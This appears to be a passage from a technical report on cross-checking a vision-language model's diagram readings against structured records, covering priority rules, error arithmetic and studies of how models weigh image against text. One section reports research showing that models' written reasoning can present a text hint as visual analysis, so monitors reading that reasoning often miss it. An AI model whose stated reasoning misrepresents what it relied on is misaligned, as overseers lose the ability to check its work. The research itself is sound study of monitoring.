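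When a field has more than two possible values, the two sources can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the reading gets 30% of equipment tags wrong and the record 10%, and that their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong tag. The record is then right in 73% of conflicts, the reading in 19% and neither in 8%. The record is still the better choice, but any rule that must pick one of the two will fail in the remaining 8%.

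Shared errors have a more misleading effect. If *c* is the share of two-valued fields on which both sources are wrong, the formula becomes:

(*a* − *c*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

In the first case, suppose the reading repeats 15 of the record's 20 errors instead of four. The record is now right in 185 of 190 conflicts, or 97%. It seems more trustworthy, but it's no more accurate than before, and comparing the two sources now misses three quarters of its errors because the reading agrees with them.

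Both error rates must also be measured against the same thing, either the drawing or the plant. A model might misread only 5% of the connections on a drawing, but if 15% of the drawn connections are out of date, the reading is wrong about the plant roughly 19% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.85). A record that is wrong about 6% of the plant's connections should then prevail on questions about the plant, even though the reading is mostly accurate about the drawing.

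### Record first

Trusting the structured text over the model's reading makes most sense when the text is the file that generated the diagram, or when a sample has shown that the text contains fewer errors than the reading. This rule also takes little computation and gives the same result every time.

For US government construction contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (1997) gives the written specifications priority wherever they differ from the drawings. This is a precedent for fixing an order in advance, but it isn't evidence that text is more accurate. The clause settles which document has authority over what the builder must deliver, whereas a cross-check tries to establish a fact.

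Under the same clause, an item that appears in only one of the two documents has the same force as if it appeared in both. That is sensible for a builder, who must install the item either way. In a cross-check, however, the rule would count a relief valve found only in the equipment list as one the model had seen in the drawing.

Trusting the text record over the image fails when the text is out of date or seems more authoritative than it is. A blog post on image-reading systems, tianpan.co's *Multimodal Channel Disagreement*, gives the example of a photograph of a visibly cracked part stamped "PASSED". Anyone who trusts the text will accept the broken part. The post doesn't measure how often this happens.

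A blanket rule also doesn't account for differences between fields. Xu and colleagues always give the text priority, although they cite research that found alcohol missing from 30% to 50% of records of fatal or serious crashes in some US states.

### Diagram first

If the question is what the drawing shows, the drawing prevails, though a conflicting record is a reason to look at it again. In another example from tianpan.co, a button on a web page displays "Submit", but the hidden label that assistive software uses is "Cancel". This can happen when the hidden label is out of date. If the question is what the user sees, only "Submit" is correct.

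The diagram can also be the better source about the real thing, especially when the record reduces a detailed measurement to a few categories.

A program has only the model's reading of the diagram, so a "diagram first" rule can let an invented detail replace a correct entry. The rule would do a lot of damage on circuit-board schematics like those in OmniSch, because models often misread the wiring. It is much safer when a person looks at the diagram before overriding the record.

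### A different order for each field

NHTSA's 2024 manual for pedestrian and cyclist crashes sets such an order. It applies to CISS, the database behind the crash study. For the vehicle's speed at impact, data from the onboard recorder come first, then NHTSA's own calculation, then a police calculation, and last the estimates of drivers, witnesses or police. Investigators also enter which source they used, so that later users can tell a recorded speed from a witness's estimate, and how large the error might be, in bands from under 2 km/h to 17–26 km/h.

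"Record first" can be ambiguous without such detail, because a record may contradict itself. Under NHTSA's 2018 manual, the police narrative takes precedence over a coded box it directly contradicts, and the officer's assessment takes precedence over witness reports. The first rule puts free text above structured text, though someone designing a cross-check might assume the opposite.

Even within one diagram, one source may need to prevail for facts about position and the other for coded facts. For example, an investigator's scale drawing might show a car at rest across the centre line, with "45 mph" printed beside the road, while the coded file places the car in its own lane and gives the speed limit as 35 mph.

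The diagram is probably the better source for the car's position, because the investigator drew it from measurements at the scene, while the record's code offers only a few broad categories. The record is probably better for the speed limit if the value came from a road database, because the number in the diagram is a copied label that the model then had to read. A rule that always favors the same source would therefore probably get one of these fields wrong.

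A drawing also contains some spatial facts in writing. Under an older contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specifications and drawings for construction* (2002), written dimensions govern, and builders may measure from the drawing only for general location and size. By that rule, a printed "12 m" should prevail over a model's estimate of the distance from pixels. GSA ranks the drawings themselves, placing large-scale drawings above small-scale ones and project-specific drawings above standard ones. Tables on a drawing prevail over conflicting information elsewhere on the drawings.

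Settling each field separately can produce values that don't fit together. In case 32548, the coded file and the researchers' summary disagree about which part of the Toyota hit the Hyundai. A rule that took the Toyota's angle from the diagram and its damaged side from the file could produce a sideways car with a frontal impact, which neither source supports. Linked fields such as these need to be decided together.

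### Weighting by reliability

A single error rate per field still doesn't show how errors vary across the diagram. Suppose the record has 6% of pipe directions wrong, while the model gets 2% wrong where the drawing is clear and 20% wrong where many lines cross. By the formula above, the record is right in about 24% of conflicts in the clear areas and 80% in the crowded ones. Weighting lets the more reliable source prevail in each area, which a fixed order for the field can't do.

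This is the most accurate rule if the weights are right, but few users will have measured error rates at that level of detail. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Nakrani points out in *A Vision Answer Is Not Evidence*, a book chapter for software developers, that a model cannot see details lost when software shrinks the image. It may therefore report high confidence in a plausible number that it could not read properly.

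Treating repeated readings as independent can also distort the weights. In the earlier case, the reading is wrong 20% of the time and the record 2%. If three readings agree with one another and contradict the record, treating them as independent lowers the chance that the record is right from 92% to 43%, so the readings would prevail. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the second and third readings add no information and the chance is still 92%.

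Weights should usually be used to choose one value rather than average the two. If the drawing gives a design pressure of 16 bar and the list gives 6 bar, the average of 11 bar is almost certainly wrong, since one source may have lost a digit. Averaging suits rough estimates of a single quantity. For example, the CISS manual averages several eyewitnesses' estimates of the same speed.

### Leaving the conflict open

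Nakrani describes a purchasing system in which a model read a subtotal as the invoice total, and the company paid the wrong amount. In the suggested fix, a program calculates the total from the other fields on the invoice. The model's figure is 5,100 and the calculated one is 5,780, so the program flags a conflict and holds the payment until a person reviews it. Neither figure prevails automatically, which is wise because the other fields also came from the image and one of them could be the misread number.

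According to Young Architect's *Construction Specifications vs Drawings*, the American Institute of Architects' standard contract conditions similarly set no fixed order between drawings and specifications, and leave the architect to interpret inconsistencies. The advantage is that a person can use evidence that neither document contains, such as a site visit or a nameplate.

At three minutes each, checking all 212 conflicts in the first case by hand would take more than ten hours and correct only 16 record errors. The record-first rule chooses the wrong value in 7.5% of those conflicts. If a person always finds the right answer, a three-minute check is therefore worthwhile when an uncorrected error would cause more than about 40 minutes of work (3 / 0.075). A wrong label in an archive may not meet that threshold, but a wrong pressure limit clearly does.

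An unresolved conflict needs a person responsible for it, a deadline and an interim value. For a pressure limit, the interim value should be the cautious one. If one source gives 6 bar and the other 16, an operator should work to 6 bar until someone settles the question, even if 16 is more likely to be right. Where no cautious value exists, the field can stay blank. NHTSA similarly tells its coders not to use contradictory witness statements that the officer hasn't clarified.

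Someone also needs the authority to resolve the conflict. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a builder who finds a discrepancy in the figures, drawings or specifications must promptly submit it to the government's contracting officer, who decides in writing. A builder who makes an adjustment without that decision bears the risk and expense.

### Sample rules for a crash scene diagram

These rules apply the same reasoning to reconstructing what happened in a crash. In an audit of what the diagram shows, a person would settle every conflict by looking at the diagram.

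| Field | Action in a conflict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle class | Use the record | Technicians examine the vehicles, while the diagram may show only outlines |
| Speed limit | Use the record if it came from a road database; otherwise check scene photographs | The figure in the diagram is a copied label |
| Resting position | Use the diagram after a person confirms the reading | Investigators draw it from measurements, and codes lose detail |
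| Distance | Use a written dimension before one measured from the drawing | Small errors in locating two points change a measured distance |
| Direction of travel | Leave open and check the coding instructions | Officers may code the direction before or after a turn |
| Damaged side and angle of impact | Settle them together, using vehicle photographs | Separate decisions can produce an impossible collision |
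| Order of collisions | Leave open and compare the narrative with the recorder data | A wrong order can lead to the wrong recorder file |
| Speed at impact | Use recorder data, then calculations, then estimates | A number written on the diagram may itself be an estimate |

The reasons in the table are based on how people usually make each source, so the table is only a starting point. Where measured error rates exist, they should replace these assumptions. If a sample leaves it unclear which source has the lower error rate, the field should either go to a person or take the value that would do less harm if wrong.

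### Making the check work in both directions

A priority rule determines which value to use now. In a bidirectional check, the conflict also changes how much to trust the record, even when the rule selects the record's value.

The 1,000 fields in the first case show how large that change is. Before the comparison, an entry has a 2% chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 0.5% (4 of 788) if the reading agrees with the entry and rises to 7.5% (16 of 212) if the reading contradicts it. In a conflict, the record is still more likely to be correct than the reading, but its entry is about 15 times as likely to be wrong as one that the reading supports.

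A system that silently replaces the value the model read loses this information. It should log both values, the revision of each source, the location on the diagram and the rule that decided the outcome, so that someone can review the conflicts for patterns. If most conflicts over design pressure involve pumps that one contractor entered, the reviewer should also check that contractor's other entries.

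The log leads to corrections only if someone has a duty to act on it. A US Department of Veterans Affairs clause reproduced by FindLaw (2019) requires builders to compare all drawings with the specifications before laying out the work and to report discrepancies promptly. It also makes them responsible for errors this comparison might have prevented. A cross-check could similarly require the record's owner to answer each report and correct the entry where better evidence shows it is wrong.

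Settled conflicts also help update the error rates behind the priority rule, but they don't replace a random sample. In the first case, the conflicts would reveal only 16 of the record's 20 errors, because the reading matches the record on the other four.

A correction to the record should come from a nameplate, a site inspection or a person who has looked at the diagram. If a program copied the model's readings straight into the record, the next cross-check would partly compare the model with its own earlier output.

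## What models do when image and text disagree

A user can enforce a priority rule by writing it into the prompt and letting the model resolve conflicts, as the crash study did, or by having a program apply the rule after the model has finished reading. Using the prompt is easier, but it works only if the model follows the rule. Models also have default tendencies when an image and a text disagree, and the instruction has to overcome any tendency that conflicts with the rule. If the tendency happens to match the rule, the model will appear to follow the instruction even if the instruction had no effect.

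### Trust in text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs questions about images, each with an accompanying text. The text supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or had nothing to do with the question. The researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text, then looked at the cases where those two answers differed. Their measure is the share of these cases in which the model, given both sources, kept its text answer:

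text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. The table shows results, as percentages, for five of the models when the text was wrong.

| | Documents: accuracy with image alone | Documents: accuracy with wrong text added | Documents: text preference | Maths problems: text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 |
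| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 38.2 | 52.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 | 84.2 |

Of the models tested, Qwen2-VL-7B read the documents best from the image alone, yet its score fell 33 points when it was also given wrong text. So skill at reading images doesn't protect a model from misleading text. The warning in every prompt that the text might contain errors didn't protect the models either.

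One task is closer to a cross-check. The models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML. In the misleading version, the HTML contained the wrong brand, as a phishing site's might. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did as well as before, but Molmo-7B-D, a small open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Larger models relied on text somewhat less. When questions about photographs came with incorrect text, LLaVA-NeXT's text preference fell from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. Phi-3.5, the only model tested for the effect of order, followed the text more often when the text came before the image, which is another reason to put the diagram first. Deng and colleagues suspect that VLMs favor text because they are trained on far more plain text than paired images and text, but their argument is theoretical.

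### Preferences that change with the task

Models sometimes favour the image and sometimes the text. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) tested five models on five kinds of conflict and calculated the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text. Across models and tasks, the result ranged from +56.8, a strong preference for the image, to −74.4, a strong preference for the text.

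Their graph task resembles checking a circuit against a netlist. The model was given a drawing of a network and a table of its connections, and had to determine whether a path joined two given nodes. The researchers had changed a few table entries so that the table implied the opposite answer from the drawing. With few connections, the models tended to follow the table. With 32 or more connections, most followed only the drawing.

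Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute such shifts to models turning to whichever source seems easier to use. This is plausible, since a large table of ones and zeros is hard to trace. But guessing could also produce part of the pattern. Two nodes in a dense network are usually connected, so a model that always answered "yes" would appear to follow the drawing whenever the original network connected them.

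Either way, the shift complicates a record-first rule. The rule matters most on dense drawings, because models read them less accurately, but these may also be the drawings where a model is least likely to follow the text.

Other tasks gave different patterns. All five models favoured the text when judging whether a function was convex. When finding the roots of a polynomial, they mostly followed the formula if the polynomial was a straight line, but relied more on the graph for higher degrees. In a few of the straight-line cases, a model gave both the root from the formula and the root from the graph, exposing the conflict.

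The researchers also tried three ways of exposing conflicts between the image and the text. They asked the model to report any mismatch, told it to work through each source in turn before comparing them, or ran it separately on each source and then a third time on the two answers. No method worked best in every case, but at least one did reasonably well when the model could already solve the task from one of the sources.

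### How far an instruction changes the answer

The simplest priority rule is a sentence telling the model which source to use. When Deng and colleagues changed "Please focus on the text to answer the question" to "Please focus on the image to answer the question", Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference fell only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Training had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, some with helpful text and others with misleading or irrelevant text. The table gives the percentage of photograph questions each version answered correctly.

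| | Wrong text | Correct text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 28.7 | 92.3 |
| With "focus on the image" | 34.3 | 92.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 71.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.8 | 92.8 |
| With "focus on the image" | 54.8 | 92.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 82.7 | 87.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered scores by about five points when the text was right, because the models used it less. Fine-tuning also helped less on maths problems, which differed most from the training examples. A user whose text is usually right might therefore lose more from such training than they gain.

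A model could reasonably take the instruction "Focus on the image" to allow some use of the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) set a clearer test in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned as a cat, and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. The model only had to report the source named in the prompt, without deciding which source was right.

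All four models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, still mixed up the sources. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had the most trouble reporting the caption, and often gave the contents of the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy depended on the set of pictures:

| Set of pictures | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 91.7% | 86.0% |
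| ImageNet100 (objects and animals) | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 31.4% | 98.4% |

With the same kind of instruction, the same model reported the image correctly 92% of the time on one dataset and 35% on CIFAR. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they may have been weak evidence compared with a clear caption. The rate at which a model follows such an instruction on clean drawings may therefore not hold for poor scans.

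Hua and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. On Pascal VOC, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could recover the contents of the picture and the caption, and whether the two agreed, all with high accuracy. The models therefore had the information needed to detect the conflict. Across models and tasks, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly their internal states grouped the examples by the source named in the prompt.

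Part of this grouping depends on attention heads, small components that move information between parts of the input. In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers found "router heads" that strengthen whichever source the prompt asks for, and "promotion heads" that favour one source whatever the prompt asks. Multiplying one router head's output by ten raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 34.5% to 44.5%. Doing the same to a promotion head that favours images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 47.5%, but cut accuracy on Pascal VOC captions from 86.0% to 55.0%. Even with direct access to the model's internals, the researchers got it to name the right source less than half the time on CIFAR-10.

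These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. But in the earlier comparison with blind reading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nearly half its joint-reading answers wrong even when told to prioritise the image.

### A formula for combining the two sources

A single rule may account for the seemingly contradictory findings of "trust in text" and "trust in images". In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) adapted a model of human perception in which people combine what they see and hear according to how reliable each seems.

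The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times as probable one answer is as the other. Here zero means that the text's answer and the image's answer are equally likely, a positive number favours the text and a negative number favours the image. The predicted preference when the model has both sources is:

*s* = *β*ₜ*e*ₜ + *β*ᵥ*e*ᵥ + *π*₀

- *π*₀ is the prior, the model's preference when it sees only the question.
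- *e*ₜ is the text evidence. The researchers measure the preference with the question and text, then subtract *π*₀.
- *e*ᵥ is the image evidence, measured in the same way with the question and image. It is usually negative, because the image supports the other answer.
- *β*ₜ and *β*ᵥ are the weights the model gives to text and image evidence. They stay the same for every example in a dataset.

The addition comes from Bayes' rule. If the text and image are independent pieces of evidence about the answer, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of those ratios add. An ideal reasoner would give both sources a weight of 1. The formula includes weights because a model may systematically discount one source.

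Qwen3.5-4B shows how a model can give images more weight and still follow the text. These are its average values on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes:

| | Evidence | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.768 | 0.477 | +2.27 |
| Image | −1.653 | 0.707 | −1.17 |
| Prior | −0.102 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | +1.00 |

To turn the total into a probability:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.00)) ≈ 0.73

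The model has about a 73% probability of choosing the text's answer, although it gives text only two thirds of the weight it gives images, because the text's evidence is almost three times as strong as the image's. If both weights were 1, the probability would be about 95%.

The researchers tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts, blurring images and replacing words in the texts to make the sources less reliable. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted the preferences on new examples in which both sources were damaged. *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.80 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and 0.69 for Gemma3-4B.

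A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained only 0.45 to 0.61. The models therefore seem to blend the sources instead of choosing one. The weights also worked for other kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Blending is a problem for a priority rule, which is meant to be all or nothing. In the example above, an instruction to put the image first might work by raising the image's weight. The weight would have to rise from 0.707 to about 1.3 to make the two answers equally likely, and to about 4.1 to give the image's answer a probability of 99%. An instruction that made the model ignore the text completely would give the image's answer a probability of only about 78%, because the model got so little from the image. Barua and colleagues didn't include priority rules in their prompts, so it remains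 open whether instructions change the weights.

Text also has a built-in advantage. On undamaged inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence for the four models. The researchers attribute this to the test material, in which the answer is written out in the text but the model has to interpret the image to find it. A structured record has the same advantage over a drawing, because a model can read "P-101 feeds V-201" directly but has to interpret the matching line.

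The formula predicts how a model scores two given answers, which isn't quite the same as what it would write. When the models could reason before choosing between the answers, their choice matched the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently. The tests also covered only fairly small open models.

### When one source is hard to read

Image quality can change which source a model follows, even if the prompt stays the same. On scanned documents, a two-pixel blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's. Sharpness could easily vary that much within a batch of old plant drawings.

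Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, studied this effect with charts. They built 229 conflicts, each pairing a chart with a written report that gives a different number. In one, the chart puts California's 2019 poverty rate at 11.8% and the report puts it at 14.8%. For comparison, they paired a picture of one arithmetic word problem with the text of another. They then made either the image or the text progressively harder to read and measured how far six small open models moved towards the unchanged source.

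In the arithmetic conflicts, five of the six models moved further when the text was damaged. In the chart conflicts, all six moved further when the chart was damaged. This reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered the models' accuracy.

A control experiment replaced each chart with a picture of a table containing the same numbers. All six models still moved further when the picture was damaged, so the effect doesn't require bars and axes. The cause is still unclear because the two kinds of conflict differ in other ways. For instance, the chart and report answer the same question, while the arithmetic sources contain two unrelated problems.

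The reversal concerns how much a model's preference shifts, not which source it prefers when both are legible. The two commercial models in the study, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern on charts, but both already followed the chart most of the time. Even when the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that the researchers could attribute to a source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4%. Most of the asymmetry arises because damaging the report could hardly move these models further towards the chart.

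That starting point is the more useful result for a cross-check. In these conflicts, both models mostly followed a legible image over a text that contradicted it, whereas Deng and colleagues found the opposite in most of theirs. A prompt telling GPT-5.6-Luna to put the record first would therefore go against what it usually does. On the arithmetic problems, however, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in 60% to 66% of its attributable answers when both sources were clean. The researchers ran GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning and Gemini-3.5-Flash with minimal reasoning, so other settings might give different results.

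The effect of the prompt's wording varied by model. On the arithmetic problems, Ghosh and colleagues compared a prompt that presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment with one that treated both equally. The neutral wording almost eliminated the difference between damaged text and damaged images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, increased it for two other models, and had no clear effect on a fourth.

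The prompt in the chart test states that the sources conflict and that neither has priority, and it allows only one answer. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would detect a conflict on their own, which bidirectional calibration depends on, or whether they would express doubt or decline to answer.

### Seeing the image but answering from something else

When a model answers from the wrong source, it may have failed to detect the right answer or failed to use it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tried to separate these explanations with 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. These pictures, like the reversed arrows in the UML test, conflict with background knowledge rather than with a supplied text.

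Ten models favoured the colour in the picture over the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases. Simple classifiers could recover the pictured colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the model answered "blue", the pictured colour, or "yellow", the usual one, so the models that answered "yellow" had still encoded the blue.

The researchers swapped internal states to confirm that models use this information. While a model processed the blue banana, they replaced the model's states at one layer with those from an ordinary yellow banana. This switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Nudging the states towards the pictured colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8 points.

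Larger models followed the image more often. InternVL2 favoured the pictured colour 58% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion, while Qwen2-VL rose from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion.

Colour is an easy case, though, because it fills much of the picture. The earlier tests of image encoders found that one hardly registered the direction of an arrow. An instruction to trust the image can at best help a model use information it already has. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give reason to think that models often have this information for large, obvious features, but a model can't report an arrowhead it never registered, whatever the instruction.

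### Reasoning that looks visual

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows why reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to check whether it obeyed an instruction to use the drawing. The model may write that it traced the pipe from P-101 to V-201 without having used the drawing.

One experiment used maths problems in which the image contained the whole question, and added a line of text suggesting a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor had indicated B. The results covered only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. Most of the hints still consistently moved answers towards the wrong option, but a line of debugging output that only implied the answer had a weaker and less consistent effect.

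A second model then read the reasoning and tried to detect the hint's influence. For models trained to reason at length, it often succeeded if the researchers told it that a hint might be present. It did worse when they asked only whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image, because the long explanations included the hint in what looked like an analysis of the picture. Models without this training mentioned the hint less often, but their shorter explanations contained more visible contradictions with the image. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.4 Mini did no better as the checker.

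A plant record is different from a professor's hint, and a model may have good reason to use it, but the user faces the same difficulty. When a model reads the drawing and the equipment list together, the statement "the drawing shows that P-101 feeds V-201" may describe the drawing, or it may repeat the list as if the model had seen the connection in the drawing.

In a study of 18 open models, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that a model often settled on its final answer before its written reasoning began or within the first few steps. Later steps more often reinforced that answer than changed it, although models trained to reason corrected themselves more often. A calibration step at the end of a prompt, like the one in the crash study, may therefore come after the model has already chosen between the image and the text.

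### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Breaking the rule even occasionally can add many errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 fields with 212 conflicts, a program that always follows the record leaves 20 errors. If a model is prompted with the same rule but breaks it in a random 10% of those conflicts, it replaces about 20 correct entries with misreadings and corrects about two wrong ones. That leaves 38 errors, nearly twice as many, and the user can't tell which fields they are in.

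Real lapses wouldn't be random, because the cue-combination formula implies that a model wrongly follows the image more often when the image evidence is strong. If strong evidence usually meant a correct reading, these lapses would do less harm than the calculation suggests. But the formula also includes background knowledge, through the prior, and lapses towards the prior favour the plausible answer over the true one, which is the kind of error a cross-check is supposed to catch.

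A program avoids the problem because it doesn't weigh evidence. For the disputed pipe in the ten-claim example, it needs only three inputs:

```
reading:  E-301 -> V-201
record:   V-201 -> E-301
rule:     record first

result:   V-201 -> E-301
log:      conflict, both values kept
```

The same inputs always give the same result, and changing the rule for one field doesn't affect the others. The user can apply a different rule later without running the model again.

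Enforcing the rule in code works properly only if the model reads the diagram without seeing the equipment list. A model that has seen the list may already have changed E-301's direction to match it, so the program has no conflict to log. Code also applies a rule consistently even when the rule is bad.

When a system accepts only a single prompt containing both sources, the prompt can ask for the diagram's value and the record's value in separate fields, with no final answer, so that a program can apply the rule. The model may still copy the record's value into the diagram's field, but the user doesn't have to rely on it to choose between the two.

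If the model must also choose between the diagram and the text, planted conflicts should be used to test how well it follows instructions about which source to trust. They should include wrong records, misleading drawings, dense diagrams and poor scans, because each can change which source a model follows. The test should be repeated whenever the model changes, because even GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had text preferences of 18% and 52% on the same documents.

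## Whether checking against a record reduces invented details

A cross-check can apply its priority rule perfectly and still leave as many invented details as before. Published studies address three questions: whether giving a model a record improves its answers, whether text extracted from the same picture works as well, and whether a checking step adds anything once the model has the record. The evidence on giving a model a record is fairly strong, but the evidence on checking is much weaker, partly because most studies score correct answers and don't count invented details.

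### Source data in place of the picture

The most direct comparison of a record with extracted text comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?* They asked three questions about each of 240 computer-generated flowcharts, 720 in all. The questions covered which boxes come directly before or after a given box, what relation joins two boxes, and how many arrows lie on the shortest path between them.

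The same model, Qwen3.5-122B, answered every question from three inputs: the image, a text version it had extracted from the image without knowing the question, and the source data behind the chart, without the image.

| Input | Correct answers | All 720 questions | Without 124 questions about unprinted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 196 | 27.2% to 28.8% | 32.9% to 34.7% |
| Extracted text | 164 | 22.8% | 27.5% |
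| Source data | 627 | 87.1% | 84.6% |

The ranges for the image allow for 11 missing responses. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, addresses one of its caveats by leaving out 124 questions whose expected answer was "connectedTo", a label in the source data. Spot checks of the images showed only plain lines for these links, so the model could not have read the label from the picture. It got 123 of these questions right from the source data and none from the image or the extracted text. Leaving them out narrows the gap between image and source data from about 59 points to about 51, so unprinted labels explain only a small part of it.

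The other caveat, which is harder to remove, is that the extracted text and the source data used different formats, and the model may have worked better with one than the other. On program flowcharts and logic circuits, answers based on the extracted format were nearly perfect once the researchers had retried the broken extractions. But those were different tasks, so those results don't show how much the format mattered here.

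Formatting errors explained little of the low accuracy on the flowcharts. At first, 44 of the 240 extractions didn't follow the required format. Retrying reduced that to two, but accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 23.5%. A program that checks whether extracted text is well formed would have accepted nearly all of the final extractions.

The extracted text did slightly worse than the image it came from, which is further reason not to treat a parts list extracted from a drawing as a record. The advantage of source data over extracted text also grew with chart size, from 38.8 points for charts with at most ten boxes to 85.2 points for those with 21 to 40.

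Source data doesn't always help. On a second collection of 200 flowcharts and 600 questions, the model scored 69.8% with the image, 67.7% with the source data and 71.0% with extracted text. A record helps less when the model can already answer from the image. Zhang and colleagues ran the main test on one family of models with reasoning turned off. Stronger models such as GPT-5.6 recover far more connections from clean diagrams, so the gap between their scores with the image and with the source data would probably be smaller.

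### One wrong connection in the record

An answer based on source data is reliable only if the connections it depends on are correct. In a separate test on up to 60 flowcharts, Zhang and colleagues changed a single connection in the source data and asked the same model the original questions. Some changes altered the correct answer, and others didn't affect it. The researchers marked every response against the original answer.

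| Change to one connection | Accuracy when it affects the answer | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 3.5% | 92.4% |
| Deleted | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Redirected to another box | 0.0% | 93.2% |

The model presumably answered from the altered text, as it should with no image to contradict it, so the low scores don't mean that it reasoned badly. For someone using a record, this means a wrong entry goes straight into the answer.

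The risk of a wrong answer therefore grows with the number of entries a question depends on. In the earlier equipment list, 6% of the entries for what a pump feeds were wrong. If a question about a flow path depends on five such entries and the errors are independent, at least one is wrong about 27% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵). Not every wrong entry would change the answer, but 6% is still too low an estimate of how often the answer will be wrong.

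Ordinary extraction errors followed a similar pattern. The researchers could predict correct answers better from whether the extracted text had all the connections a question needed than from whether it had the whole chart right. This held for exact matches, but they found no clear advantage with a score that gives partial credit.

### A plant file against a plant drawing

The benefit is smaller for engineering drawings. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* describes ChatP&ID, a chat system for piping diagrams. The researchers used the sample DEXPI sheet with the two pumps and two heat exchangers, and asked 19 questions, such as which valves an operator must close to isolate a tank. They gave each model a high-resolution image, the original plant file, or a shortened graph made from that file. The image included the equipment specification tables, so models could look up pressures and flow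 rates there too.

| | Image | Plant file | Shortened graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The improvement was largest on questions that require exact tracing or complete lists. When GPT-5 received the graph instead of the image, its score rose from 0.67 to 0.92 on flow paths, but only from 0.93 to 1.00 on the one question that required a summary of the process.

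These scores are averages of four grades, not percentages of correct answers. GPT-5-mini compared each response with a written reference answer and graded it for relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence. A response that confidently invents a pressure can therefore still get a fair number of points. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku misread a safety valve's set pressure from the image and scored 0.2 for correctness, but 0.6 for relatedness because it had given a pressure for the right valve. The lowest possible grade also appears to be 0.2, since the researchers rescaled grades from a 1-to-5 scale.

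Model judges compare text with text reasonably well, so the ranking of the three inputs is probably right. But the study covers one simple sheet and doesn't separate invented values from missing ones. It also gave the models each input separately, so, like the flowchart study, it shows what happens when a record replaces the drawing.

### Descriptions written from the same diagram

Extracted text can still help a model that reads diagrams poorly, especially if it comes from a system that reads them better. In *When Does Auxiliary Modality Matter in Solving Geometric Problems?*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave six model configurations geometry problems with their diagrams, then added text. One addition was a formal list of shapes, lines and circles that a specialised program had extracted from the diagram. Another was a description in ordinary language by OpenAI's o4-mini. Both came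 from the same diagram, so neither counts as an independent record.

This table gives the percentage of correct answers on Geometry3K, one of the two problem sets, for four of the configurations:

| | Problem and diagram | With formal list | With o4-mini's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.9 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
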